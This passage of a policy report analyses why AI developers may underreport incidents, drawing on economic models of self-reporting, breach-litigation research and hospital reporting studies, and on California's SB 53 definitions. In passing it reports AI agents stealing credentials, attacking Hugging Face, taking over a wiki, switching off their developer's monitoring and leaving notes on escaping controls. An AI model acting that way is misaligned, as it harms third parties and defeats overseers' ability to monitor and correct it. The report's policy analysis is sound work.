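Abraham and colleagues used the state's figures as the closest available approximation to the true count. That is reasonable for crashes on public streets, which have witnesses, but it assumes that companies report as required, and the hospitals and nursing homes often did not. The comparison also used monthly totals. Matching individual collisions would have shown how many appeared in both sources and allowed a capture-recapture estimate.

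For other kinds of AI incident, the obvious lists to compare are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both are built on news reports, as Mengesha and colleagues note, so they will tend to include the same widely covered incidents and miss the same unpublicised ones. Capture-recapture would then badly underestimate the total. Mengesha and colleagues use the databases only to set a lower bound on harm, and even that is difficult because it is unclear what to count as one incident. In their study of chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, 12 database entries from 2025 represented somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

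A proper record review would need a random sample of a developer's agent runs, including runs that set off no alarm. Outside reviewers would have to read the logs, apply one fixed interpretation of the legal definition, and compare the results with the confidential reports the authority received. The sample would have to be very large. If, hypothetically, one run in 100,000 contained a reportable incident, a million runs would contain about ten. Software would have to do the first screening, as the nurses did for the hospital review, and the count would miss any incidents it overlooked.

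Companies already hold much of the data needed to measure underreporting. McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that many firms collect user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws without calling them incidents. Outsiders have seen far less. METR's investigation covered a single episode at OpenAI, and California's count of the company's losses of control came from OpenAI itself. Neither is a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the total number of incidents, which is needed to calculate a reporting rate.

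Even with full access, an auditor's review would not be independent of the developer's reports, because both would rely on the developer's own monitoring. Incidents in which an agent disabled that monitoring could be missing from both lists, so the estimate would be too low for some of the most serious incidents. Records from outside the company, such as the evidence Hugging Face gathered on its own servers, would make a better second list.

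## The economics of deciding whether to report

A company that has recognised a reportable incident can report it or stay silent. Economists model this choice as a comparison of costs. Reporting has a fairly certain cost now, while silence costs nothing unless somebody finds out, and then it may cost more. These models cover only deliberate silence, so they do not apply to the hospital staff who did not realise that an infection was reportable. But for a company that understands its duty, the models suggest that the fines in the American AI laws are often too small to change the decision.

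### Charging less for a confession

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the model that many later studies start from. In this model, companies can do something harmful, such as dumping untreated waste, and they differ in how much they would gain from it. The authority inspects a random share of companies, always finds out whether they did it, and fines those that did. Companies know the fine and the chance of inspection, and they are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average cost.

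If the fine is s and the probability of inspection is p, a company that dumps pays an average fine of ps. It will dump only if it gains at least that much. Suppose there are 1,000 factories, the fine is $10 million and the chance of inspection is 20%. The expected fine is then $2 million. If 100 factories would save more than that by dumping, the authority makes 200 inspections, catches about 20 of the 100 and collects about $200 million.

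Now the authority offers a deal. A factory that admits dumping pays a smaller sum, r, and escapes inspection. Everyone else faces the same odds and the same fine as before. A factory that has dumped will confess if:

r ≤ ps

Here, that means any charge up to $2 million. At exactly $2 million, the factory is indifferent, and Kaplow and Shavell assume it tells the truth. A real authority could charge slightly less to make sure that it does.

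Deterrence stays the same because dumping still costs a factory $2 million on average, whether it confesses or risks inspection. The same 100 factories dump, but all of them now confess, so the authority inspects only 20% of the other 900. It makes 180 inspections instead of 200 and still collects $200 million. A much lower charge would also bring in confessions, but it would encourage more factories to dump by making dumping cheaper.

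The deal also removes risk, because a factory that faced a one-in-five chance of losing $10 million now pays a known amount. If its owners dislike risk, they will pay somewhat more than $2 million for certainty, and the authority can raise the charge to that amount without discouraging the factory from confessing or weakening deterrence.

Arun Malik's independent 1993 model of self-reported pollution likewise showed that an authority can achieve the same compliance more cheaply by not auditing polluters who confess. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) added the benefit of early repair. Companies that report always clean up when it is worthwhile, whereas silent ones do so only if the authority catches them. Innes also pointed out that the government can threaten silent companies with very heavy penalties at no cost, since companies that report never pay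 them, and a heavier threat lets it inspect less.

Innes's point about repair applies to AI with a qualification. A developer whose agent has stolen a password has its own reasons to change that password, even if it tells nobody. It has less reason to help with repairs that only others can make, such as replacing credentials stolen from another company or fixing the same flaw in a rival's systems, and its silence delays those repairs.

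In the factory example, the authority has to process 100 payments instead of about 20, so it saves money only if an inspection costs more than four times as much as handling a payment. It must also keep doing the 180 remaining inspections, even though they find nothing because all the guilty factories have confessed. A government looking for savings might cancel them, but the chance of detection would then fall to zero and the factories would have no reason to confess.

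### When publicity costs more than the fine

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the state sets both the fine for staying silent and the fine for confessing. An AI developer may worry less about fines than about losing customers, bad press and lawsuits. The authority can't reduce those losses for developers that report unless the legislature restricts lawsuits.

Let L be what the company loses if the incident becomes public, F the fine for failing to report it, and p the detection probability, meaning the chance that the authority learns of an unreported incident by another route. Assume that the incident becomes public if the authority finds it, that reports are public too, and that the state does not fine the company for the incident itself. The company then reports only if:

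L ≤ p(L + F)

In an invented example, a company that reports an incident loses $50 million to lawsuits and bad publicity. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of being caught, in which case it loses the same $50 million and pays a $1 million fine. Silence therefore costs $10.2 million on average (0.2 × $51 million), so the company stays silent. It would do so even if the fine were ten times as large.

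To deter silence by fines alone, the state would need a fine of at least L(1 − p)/p, which is $200 million here. The necessary fine falls quickly as detection becomes more likely:

| Detection probability | Fine needed if publicity costs $50 million |
|---|---|
| 5% | $950 million |
| 20% | $200 million |
| 50% | $50 million |
| 80% | $12.5 million |
| 98% | About $1 million |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would therefore persuade the company to report only if the company were almost certain that the incident would come out. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would persuade only companies that expected to lose $250,000 or less from publicity. The $3 million that New York can impose for later violations would raise that limit to $750,000.

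However, the legal maximum understates what a company risks by hiding an incident. Customers who would forgive an accident may leave over a cover-up, and a court may award more to victims who could have protected themselves if they had known. F should include every loss caused by the silence itself. For a large developer, those losses could conceivably reach $200 million, but no law sets them, so the company can only guess their size.

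A loss of $50 million from publicity is plausible. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, cite an earlier finding that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach. For a company worth $2.4 billion, that would be about $50 million. Leading AI developers are worth far more, although nobody knows whether investors would react to an escaped agent as they did to stolen data.

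Confidentiality can make reporting the less expensive choice for the company, even with the fine still at only $1 million and the detection probability unchanged. If the authority keeps reports secret but one in ten leaks, reporting costs the company $5 million on average (0.1 × $50 million), which is less than the $10.2 million expected cost of staying silent.

This result depends on how the incident would otherwise come out. The $5 million figure is correct if the only danger is an audit by the authority, which a company that has reported no longer needs to fear. But a confidential report doesn't stop a victim or a journalist from finding out. If the 20% chance of discovery comes from them, the incident stays secret only when the report doesn't leak and no outsider discovers it. The chance of publicity is then 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), so reporting costs $14 million and silence is cheaper again.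 To reverse that, the state would have to raise the fine to $20 million or cut leaks to about one report in 200.

Confidentiality therefore does more to encourage reporting of incidents that only an auditor could uncover than of those with outside witnesses. The case of the agent that switched off its developer's monitoring software would suit confidential reporting, provided somebody audited the developer. Without audits or witnesses, the incident would almost certainly go undetected, so even a small risk of a leak would keep the company silent.

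### What audits would have to achieve

Laube and Böhme applied this reasoning to laws that require companies to report security breaches to an authority. Their model has two companies with connected systems, so a breach at one can spread to the other. The authority learns from reports and advises companies on how to protect themselves. It also audits companies at random and fines those with unreported breaches.

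A company in this model reports a breach it has found only if the probability of an audit is at least:

disclosure cost ÷ (disclosure cost + fine)

This rearranges the earlier condition to give the detection probability. In one of their examples, the fine equals the direct damage from a breach and the disclosure cost is a fifth of that, so auditing about 17% of companies is enough. With the invented disclosure cost of $50 million and fine of $1 million, the authority would have to audit 98%.

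In the model, more auditing raises the total cost to society except at the threshold where companies begin to report, when the benefit may outweigh the cost. The authority should therefore audit just often enough to make companies report, or not audit at all. Auditing is worthwhile when breaches spread easily between companies, disclosure costs little, the authority gives useful advice, and companies detect most of their own breaches. If disclosure is expensive and the advice is poor, society does better in the model when the law is not enforced, even though companies then report nothing.

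For AI, the value of the authority's advice is the hardest of these conditions to judge. If developers' agents can exploit the same flaws, one developer's report could help others prevent an incident. But California's annual summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so they may be too late and too general to help developers much.

### Incidents that would have come out anyway

In the simplest version of Kaplow and Shavell's model, every company faces the same chance of detection, so either all the guilty ones report or none do. Kaplow and Shavell recognised that real companies behave differently and gave three likely reasons. The discount for reporting may be too small. Some companies underestimate the penalty or the chance of being caught, or don't know they have broken a rule. Others know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely.

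*Fairness and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Friehe, 2006) models offenders who learn privately, and only after the act, how easily the authority could catch them, for instance because they noticed a witness. Those who expect to get caught confess, and those who left few traces stay silent.

In the invented example, the expected cost of not reporting an incident is $51 million multiplied by its chance of detection. When reports are public and cost $50 million, the company reports only incidents that have at least a 98% chance of coming out, so the authority is told almost entirely about events it would soon have heard of anyway. When reports are confidential and cost $5 million, the cut-off falls to about 10%, and the authority starts to learn about incidents it would otherwise have missed.

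OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack but not its agents' takeover of the German wiki. That choice fits this pattern, though no law required OpenAI to disclose either incident, and other explanations are possible.

An authority that wants to set the right discount has to estimate the detection probability, which is hard because it does not know how many incidents it misses. If it thinks it would find 40% of hidden violations and charges those who confess 40% of the full fine, companies that put the chance at 20% will stay silent. It can lower the charge to allow for its uncertainty, but that makes violations cheaper for everyone.

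Companies also influence how likely detection is. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, modelled an AI vendor that decides how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. Better access for auditors helps the vendor satisfy buyers, but it also produces evidence that an enforcer can use. The vendor therefore provides only the minimum access that buyers require. When buyers can't easily switch to another vendor, they have less reason to monitor the system, so detection becomes less likely and the vendor spends less on preventing harm.

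In this model, incident reporting gives the regulator evidence that the vendor cannot suppress, which pushes the vendor to prevent more harm. The assumption that the vendor cannot suppress this evidence is reasonable when it comes from customers, such as a hospital that sees an AI system give dangerous advice. The assumption is much weaker when the vendor must report on itself. A vendor that makes its system hard to audit also lowers the chance that anyone will discover a missing report, so it has less reason to file one.

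### Mistakes, doubtful cases and honest ignorance

The basic model assumes that inspections are never wrong. Kaplow and Shavell dropped this assumption and found that errors strengthen the case for rewarding confessions. If inspectors sometimes clear the guilty, the authority has to inspect more often to keep up deterrence, so it saves more by not inspecting those who confess. But it must also offer a larger discount for confessing. Friehe mentions an estimate that about one legal judgment in eight is wrong. If inspectors wrongly cleared one guilty factory in eight, the expected fine in the earlier example would fall from $2 million to $1.75 million, and a factory would no longer confess if the fine for confessing were $2 million.

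Wrongful penalties can lead innocent parties to confess. If one in eight inspections of an innocent factory also ended in a fine, the factory would expect to lose $250,000 (0.2 × 0.125 × $10 million), and it would confess to something it had not done if confessing cost less than that. Friehe rules this out by assuming that the charge for confessing is never lower than the innocent party's expected fine. The American AI laws do not charge for a report, so a developer unsure whether an event must be reported may find it cheaper to file than to risk a penalty, which is one source of defensive reporting.

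Companies can also miss their own incidents. Laube and Böhme assume in their illustrations that companies fail to detect 20% of breaches. In their model, auditors find every breach but can't tell whether the company knew about it, so a company that honestly missed one pays the same fine as a company that hid it. This gives companies a reason to look harder for breaches. But a fine large enough to deter concealment also falls heavily on companies that had nothing to hide, which is part of why they think it may be difficult to set penalties that leave society better off. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), which presents a companion model, suggests that companies required to report breaches spend too much on detecting them and too little on preventing them.

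In California, by contrast, the deadline runs only from the day of discovery. This is fairer to a developer that did not know of an incident, but it leaves the state with the harder job of establishing what the company knew and when, and it removes the penalty for not looking.

### The people inside the company

The executive who decides whether to report an incident may have different interests from the shareholders. Suppose a confidential report would cost the company $5 million and silence would cost it $10.2 million. The shareholders would want the company to report, but silence is still better for an executive who expects the board to dismiss whoever brings it bad news and who expects to have changed jobs before anyone discovers the incident.

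In *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, Angelucci and Han (2015) studied a related conflict between an employer and an employee. The employee can do something convenient but harmful to the employer and others, such as skipping a slow safety procedure. The employer can pay for good behaviour or tolerate the misconduct. An employee who has misbehaved can confess to the authority before any accident happens. If the employee stays silent and an accident follows, the authority may audit the company and fine both the company and the employee.

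An employer can buy an employee's silence by promising to cover the employee's fine if the authority convicts. When both sides are risk-neutral and can make such payments, they choose whatever is cheaper for them jointly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the full fine is $9 million for the company and $1 million for an engineer, and that if they stay silent there is a 20% chance that an accident, an audit and a conviction all follow. Their combined expected loss from silence is $2 million, so they will report if their reduced fines for reporting total no more than that.

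Angelucci and Han found that the authority should then let the engineer off completely and charge the company the whole $2 million. The company will accept even though its own expected fine is only $1.8 million, because to keep the engineer quiet it would have to promise to pay the $1 million personal fine, which adds $200,000 to the average cost of silence. Amnesty for the engineer therefore makes tolerating misconduct more expensive for the employer, and some employers start to prevent it. Discounts can thus increase deterrence with the same number of audits, even though misconduct has become more tempting for the employee, whereas in Kaplow and Shavell's model they saved money on enforcement without changing deterrence.

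When the company monitors its staff and turns in an employee, Angelucci and Han would instead give the company a partial discount and impose the full penalty on the employee. They note that American and European schemes often protect the employees involved when the company reports.

The employee in the model gains from breaking the rules. This fits an engineer who put off a security fix better than on-call staff who misjudged an alert. An engineer at an AI company may also fear dismissal or a ruined reputation more than a government fine, and an amnesty would not protect against either. The model relies on contracts that a company might be unable to enforce, or embarrassed to put in writing. If the company cannot promise to cover an employee's fine, it loses one way to buy silence, but also a way to encourage a reluctant employee to confess.

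### Waiting, and reporting more than once

These models mostly treat reporting as a single decision, but a company can wait to see whether anyone notices the incident and report only once discovery looks likely. The discount Kaplow and Shavell recommend, s(1 − p), could discourage waiting because it shrinks from a large reduction when the authority has no evidence to a small one when investigators are closing in.

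The business school ESMT Berlin describes a model by a researcher named Sun that accounts for when companies report. The regulator inspects periodically and pays a company that reports a hazard. The payment shrinks every day until the next inspection, at a rate tied to what the company gains by delaying, and then returns to its highest level. By waiting, a company would lose at least as much in payment as it would gain from the delay, so it reports at once.

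The AI laws set deadlines but don't reward developers for reporting early. A Californian developer is in the same legal position whether it reports on the first day or the fifteenth, unless death or serious injury is imminent. It can use the two weeks to investigate, which may improve the report, or to find out whether anyone else knows.

A company that deals with the same regulator for years also has to consider how one report will affect the next. In an extension of their model to acts of different severity, Kaplow and Shavell concluded that the authority should inspect companies most often when they admit nothing and never when they admit to the gravest acts, because only a company that has understated its conduct has anything left to hide. A real regulator could well treat a report of a serious incident as grounds for an investigation instead. If the company in the earlier example expected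 extra scrutiny to cost it $6 million, reporting confidentially would cost it $11 million in total, and it would stay silent.

Repeated incidents can also make silence riskier. Suppose a company has hidden ten incidents, each with a 20% chance of surfacing by itself, and that an investigation into any one of them would uncover the rest. The chance that they all come out is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If publicity still costs $50 million for each incident, silence costs an average of $45.5 million per incident, almost as much as reporting. With 18 incidents, reporting everything from the start would have cost less. One investigation can plausibly uncover many other incidents. California's inquiry into OpenAI began with one well-known attack and, according to the state, led to an admission of more than 80 losses of control.

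This should encourage a company to be open from the beginning. But a company that has already hidden 17 incidents may not report an eighteenth that it would have reported if its record were clean, because the report could lead investigators to the others. An authority could offer a one-time amnesty for old incidents, though companies that expected another amnesty later would have less reason to report in the meantime.

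### Incidents that break no rule

The deal Kaplow and Shavell describe works by reducing a penalty for wrongdoing. Their results also hold when harm happens by chance, as when a company takes precautions against a chemical leak and has to report any leak that occurs. But the company still pays for the leak, and that payment makes it careful. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is not in itself a violation, so the state has no penalty to reduce. If the state's penalties were the only costs, reporting would be free, and even a tiny chance of being caught not reporting would be enough to make every company report.

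Lawsuits and publicity take the place of the missing penalty, but the state does not set them at the level that would leave deterrence unchanged. In the example, a hidden incident costs the company $10.2 million on average. If the company obeyed a public reporting duty, an incident would cost it $50 million, which would give it a much stronger reason to prevent incidents or to avoid discovering them. A confidential channel would lower the cost to $5 million if an audit were the only other way the incident could come out. The authority would get its report, but the company would have less reason to prevent the next incident than if it had kept quiet.

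To restore the original incentive, the authority would have to charge the company $5.2 million for reporting, which would be hard to justify when the company had broken no rule. A government may still prefer the confidential channel. Kaplow and Shavell count savings on enforcement but not the value of the information to others. If one developer's account of how an agent escaped helps several others prevent similar escapes, that benefit could outweigh the reporting company's weaker incentive.

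## Liability and litigation as reasons to stay silent

In the worked example, lawsuits would account for part of the $50 million that publicity cost the company. Companies and their lawyers often give the risk of being sued as a reason to keep quiet about incidents. Research on data breaches partly supports this, since lawyers and investigators describe not writing down findings so that plaintiffs cannot get them. The evidence from hospitals is more mixed, and one large hospital system faced fewer lawsuits after it began admitting its errors.

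### How a report can hurt the company that files it

Suppose that in April the developer files a full report on the agent that switched off its monitoring software. The developer admits that the agent used an administrator's password and that staff had known since March that agents could get hold of it.

People may learn from the report that they have grounds to sue. A customer whose files the agent copied during the six unmonitored hours might otherwise never find out. The report also gives that customer evidence, because American courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it.

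The dates in an incident report can hurt a developer in court as much as the facts it describes. A court deciding whether a company was negligent considers what the company knew or should have known, and how it responded. If another agent uses the same password in May to wreck a customer's database, the April report is proof that the developer had known of the danger since March.

The report may also contradict what the company told its customers. If the developer promised on its website that it monitored its agents at all times, the six-hour gap makes the promise false. A consumer protection agency might then bring a case over the promise, even if the incident itself broke no law.

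Fear of such suits discourages developers from reporting an incident, whereas SB 53's penalty for failing to report gives large developers a reason to file. A legislature that lowered the fine to make companies less nervous would probably get fewer reports. SB 53 can also discourage reporting when a report would reveal that a developer departed from its own safety framework, since the law penalises that too. New York's RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue under it, but a victim could still sue for negligence over the same incident.

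State officials used OpenAI's own account in several of these ways after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI named itself as the source of the attack on 21 July. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to preserve eleven categories of records (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They took the wording of three categories from OpenAI's announcement. For example, OpenAI had said that its models used publicly exposed credentials on other services, and the attorneys general asked it to keep all records of those cases. They also asked it to keep all records of how it became aware of the attack and of any internal investigation, and warned of court sanctions if it failed to do so.

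OpenAI would probably have received the letter even if it had said less, because the attorneys general took some of their most serious accusations from Reuters and from Hugging Face's technical report. One accusation was that an agent had left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's controls.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office then issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) under the state's deceptive trade practices law. The subpoena defines the incident mainly by citing OpenAI's announcement and Hugging Face's report. It orders OpenAI to name every employee who raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and to hand over the related documents. An engineer's internal warning can therefore become evidence of what the company knew, just as a report to the state can. OpenAI must also explain who destroyed any relevant document that no longer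 exists, when and why, but it can't be made to produce analyses that were never written.

On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC could compare the two sets to check whether the companies' public claims matched what they knew. It also plans to make senior executives testify.

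Companies that stayed silent about incidents still faced FTC attention. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the agency's investigation came amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that companies had not previously disclosed. A company that hides an incident avoids creating a record that plaintiffs could use against it, but if the incident comes out, it risks being accused of concealment as well as of causing the incident.

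### What hospital executives said

Hospital executives expect public reporting to bring lawsuits. Weissman, Annas and colleagues (2005), in *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems*, surveyed leaders of randomly selected hospitals about state reporting systems. They interviewed executives from 203 hospitals in 2002 and 2003, according to HealthDay, a health news service. Massachusetts and Colorado required reports and let the public see some of the information. Pennsylvania and Florida required reports but kept them confidential, and Georgia and Texas had no mandatory system.

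At least three-quarters of the executives said that mandatory, non-confidential systems encourage lawsuits, according to a summary of the survey, *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals*. More than two-thirds said that such systems discourage reporting inside the hospital. Executives in the states with confidential systems said they were more likely to report certain incidents than executives in the states with public systems.

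All of these findings are based on stated attitudes. The executives had an obvious interest in telling researchers that public reporting does harm, because they would be subject to it. With only two states in each group, the difference between confidential and public systems could also have come from something else about those states.

Some of the fear may fade with experience. Hospital executives who worked under mandatory systems were more supportive of non-confidential reporting than those who did not, according to California Healthline's *Most Hospitals Do Not Support Mandated Medical Error Reporting Systems*. Alternatively, such laws may have been easier to pass in states where hospitals objected less.

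Executives' statements about what they would report are also a poor guide to what hospitals do report. Over 90% of executives in the survey said their hospital would tell the state about serious injuries, but the federal review of patients discharged in 2008 found that hospitals had reported only three of 35 reportable events. The comparison is loose, because the hospitals and years differ and executives can't report events that staff never bring to them. Still, the gap is large enough that it should lower confidence in the survey's other answers about behaviour.

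### What breach lawyers keep out of writing

Better evidence comes from *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on interviews with 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others about their own work after cyberattacks. Companies that suspect a breach often call a lawyer first. The lawyer then hires the technical investigators, largely in the hope of protecting their findings with an evidentiary privilege, a rule that keeps a document or communication out of court.

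In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and work-product protection covers material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A court may decide that neither applies to a breach investigation, because the investigation also serves ordinary business purposes, such as fixing the security flaw.

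In 2019, a hacker stole the data of 100 million customers of Capital One, an American bank. The bank's law firm had the security company Mandiant investigate, and Mandiant wrote a report on how the breach happened, which defences had failed and what the bank should do next. Customers sued and asked for the report. In 2020, the court ordered the bank to hand it over, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different if nobody had expected a lawsuit.

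Many lawyers responded by having investigators put less in writing. None of the 23 breach lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer commissioned written reports in about 75% of cases before the ruling and in less than 25% afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

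When lawyers do allow a report, they edit it heavily. One asked investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several did not want recommendations in writing, because if an investigator lists nine improvements and the company makes only three, a plaintiff suing over the next breach can point to the other six.

The incidents people could learn the most from are the least likely to produce a report. Lawyers said they were more willing to commission one when the company's security had been good, and less willing when it had been very poor or a lawsuit looked likely. One said some findings are "just so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing". Anyone who later studied the available reports would therefore overestimate the quality of corporate security.

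The company itself can also fail to learn from the incident. Lawyers often limit discussion of the findings to a small group of decision-makers, and technical staff may have to leave a call once they have supplied the facts. Investigators complained that this leaves IT teams with nothing to show managers when they ask for money to fix the problem. Most of the lawyers were less worried, and many thought a spoken briefing was enough.

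How lawyers respond to a regulator depends on its power. One law firm never gave regulators documents and offered to answer questions orally instead. Another lawyer always complied with the Securities and Exchange Commission, because the client would have to deal with it again. Many lawyers thought the FTC's requests weren't worth complying with, because they expected it either to lack the staff to bring a case or to punish the company whether or not it cooperated. A state insurance regulator could usually get what it wanted from the insurers it oversaw by threatening their licences. Other pressures can evidently outweigh lawyers' fear of litigation.

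These findings are lawyers' accounts of what happens in practice, a kind of evidence that falls between stated attitudes and observed behaviour. Lawyers have little reason to invent stories about suppressing reports, so their accounts deserve more weight than the hospital executives' predictions. But Schwarcz and colleagues did not watch the investigations or count the reports, and they caution that interviews cannot show how common a practice is. Law firms' published advice does match what the lawyers told them. In *Privilege Under Pressure* (2025), the firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to assume that privilege will not cover their communications with forensic investigators, and to save substantive updates for phone calls where possible.

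Lawyers may be more cautious than the risk of litigation warrants. Most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit, and few of those lawsuits that are filed reach the stage at which plaintiffs can demand documents. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that law firms specialising in breaches have a commercial reason to stress legal privilege, because it keeps lawyers, rather than engineers, in charge of the response. If they are right, reducing companies' actual legal risk might have little effect until lawyers change their advice.

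Privilege protects communications and analysis but not the underlying facts, so plaintiffs in the Capital One case could still get event logs and network diagrams. Plaintiffs suing over an AI incident might likewise get the agents' logs. But those could run to millions of lines, and without the developer's analysis they would struggle to work out what the agents had done and why nobody stopped them.

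### The hospital system that admitted its errors

Lawyers who advise silence assume that candour leads to more or costlier claims. Others argue that patients sue because they feel deceived, and that honesty therefore prevents lawsuits. When Schwartz (2013) reviewed the dispute in *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, the effect of malpractice suits on hospitals' safety work was still "hotly contested".

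The University of Michigan Health System tested the question in practice. In July 2001 it began to admit fault and offer compensation whenever its own investigation found a medical error. When it found none, it explained why and, if necessary, fought the claim. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, compared its claims before and after the change:

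| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost per lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

In the hospital system's own claims records, the rate of lawsuits fell by about 65%, and total liability costs fell by 59% relative to revenue.

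The programme may not explain all of the improvement. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. A 1994 state law had also capped some damages and made suits harder to bring. Kachalia and colleagues therefore claim only that a hospital system can disclose errors and offer compensation without raising its liability costs. That is still enough to address the worry among some doctors and risk managers that admitting an error means unlimited payouts.

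Staff also kept reporting incidents, even though the hospital now used its reporting systems to decide what to disclose. They reported 2,660 incidents to the hospital's risk managers in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008. Again, the programme may not have caused the rise. Reports had already jumped from 360 to 2,622 between 1998 and 2000, and the biggest later increase came in 2005, well after the programme began. The totals also include near misses and general concerns, so they are not a count of injuries.

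The arrangement suited Michigan unusually well because the hospital employed nearly all its doctors and owned the company that insured them. It generally settled claims in its own name, so settlements rarely put an individual doctor on the federal malpractice record. It also offered money along with the admission, so the results may not apply to an organisation that discloses without offering money.

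An AI developer would find some of this hard to copy. A hospital can usually identify the injured patient, apologise and agree a sum. A developer whose agents have broken into several companies' systems may not know everyone they affected, and admitting fault to one victim could help the others sue. State attorneys general may also want changes to how the developer tests its models, and an apology and payment can't settle that.

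### Silence where lawsuits are less common

Hospitals underreport even in less litigious countries such as Croatia, which suggests that fear of lawsuits is not the main cause. Croatian law obliges hospitals to report serious adverse events, but only 49 of 63 hospitals filed full reports in 2014, according to *Culture of Blame*. The official record for that year listed 17 events for the whole country, which is implausibly few. The study attributes the underreporting mainly to staff's fear of blame, punishment and stigma.

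Health leaders in Indonesia gave similar reasons in *Factors contributing to under-reporting of patient safety incidents in Indonesia*, including punishment, lack of feedback and weak leadership. Neither country is known for malpractice litigation on the American scale. These two cases show that hospitals can underreport incidents without much pressure from lawsuits, though a proper test would compare reporting rates with the number of lawsuits in many countries.

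In the surveys on drug side effects, only about 20% of health workers cited legal fears, which also suggests that liability is one of several causes. Fear of an employer may deter reporting about as much as fear of legal action. *The Effective Strategies to Avoid Medication Errors and Improving Reporting Systems* cites studies in which 16–20% of nurses did not report incidents because they feared losing their jobs.

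Liability probably has its greatest effect after someone has recognised an incident, when lawyers help to decide what the organisation writes down and whom it tells. It explains fairly well why a company would investigate a breach thoroughly without producing a report, but not why a nurse fails to recognise an infection as reportable.

### What AI developers have to fear

AI developers are more like the breached companies than the nurses. Their incidents are technical and often invisible to outsiders, and their lawyers have to interpret the reporting law before anyone files. Liability may therefore explain more of any silence among developers than it does in hospitals, although there seems to be no study of AI developers comparable to the breach interviews.

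McGregor thinks liability is already a major obstacle to reporting. Plaintiffs must show harm to win damages, so a company that keeps a candid list of the harms its AI has caused is compiling evidence for them. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits waiting, and McGregor expects courts to extend product liability to AI as well. McGregor has catalogued AI incidents for eight years, but these views don't establish how much companies withhold.

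McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could get problems fixed, but breach investigators said that lawyers often garbled technical recommendations when passing them on. Other developers and the state would also learn nothing from a requirement that omitted the incident behind it.

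The threat of litigation did not simply silence OpenAI in August. On 26 August it published the technical report containing the dates most damaging to it, three weeks after the attorneys general had written to it and two days after the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced its subpoena. Its lawyers may have concluded that investigators would get the dates anyway and that OpenAI should publish them first, with its own explanation. Over the same weeks OpenAI said nothing in public about its agents' takeover of the German wiki, though fear of lawsuits is only one possible reason.

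Insurers could give companies a reason to write down what they find after an AI incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major AI claim. If insurers required the report, a developer expecting a large payout would lose money by not writing up its findings. The paper also recommends that governments clarify who is liable for what and make voluntary reporting easier.

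Cyber insurers have had the same opportunity for years and have mostly not taken it. Those interviewed by Schwarcz and colleagues almost never received written findings. Insurers also pay for their customers' lawsuits, so a document that helped a plaintiff could cost them money, and some feared that customers would leave for a less demanding rival. But a firm demand can work. One lawyer described a foreign insurer that refused to pay a claim until it saw the forensic report, and the company handed it over.

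## Narrow readings of definitions and uninformative reports

A company that fears a lawsuit can often avoid disclosing an incident without breaking the law, either by reading the legal definition narrowly or by filing an uninformative report. How easily it can do so depends on the wording of the reporting duty. Under SB 53, for example, a developer might not have to report that thieves had copied its most dangerous model.

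### California's definition, part by part

The definition of a critical safety incident in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers four kinds of event:

| Kind of event | What happens | Words that narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering | Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission | "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm | "catastrophic risk" |
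| Loss of control | A developer or user loses control of a frontier model | "causing death or bodily injury" |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | outside an "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior"; "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. But if a thief copies the weights and sells them, the developer does not have to report the theft until it leads to someone's death or injury. A report made then is too late to prevent that harm, and the developer may never make one, because it has no easy way to learn what the thief did with the copy.

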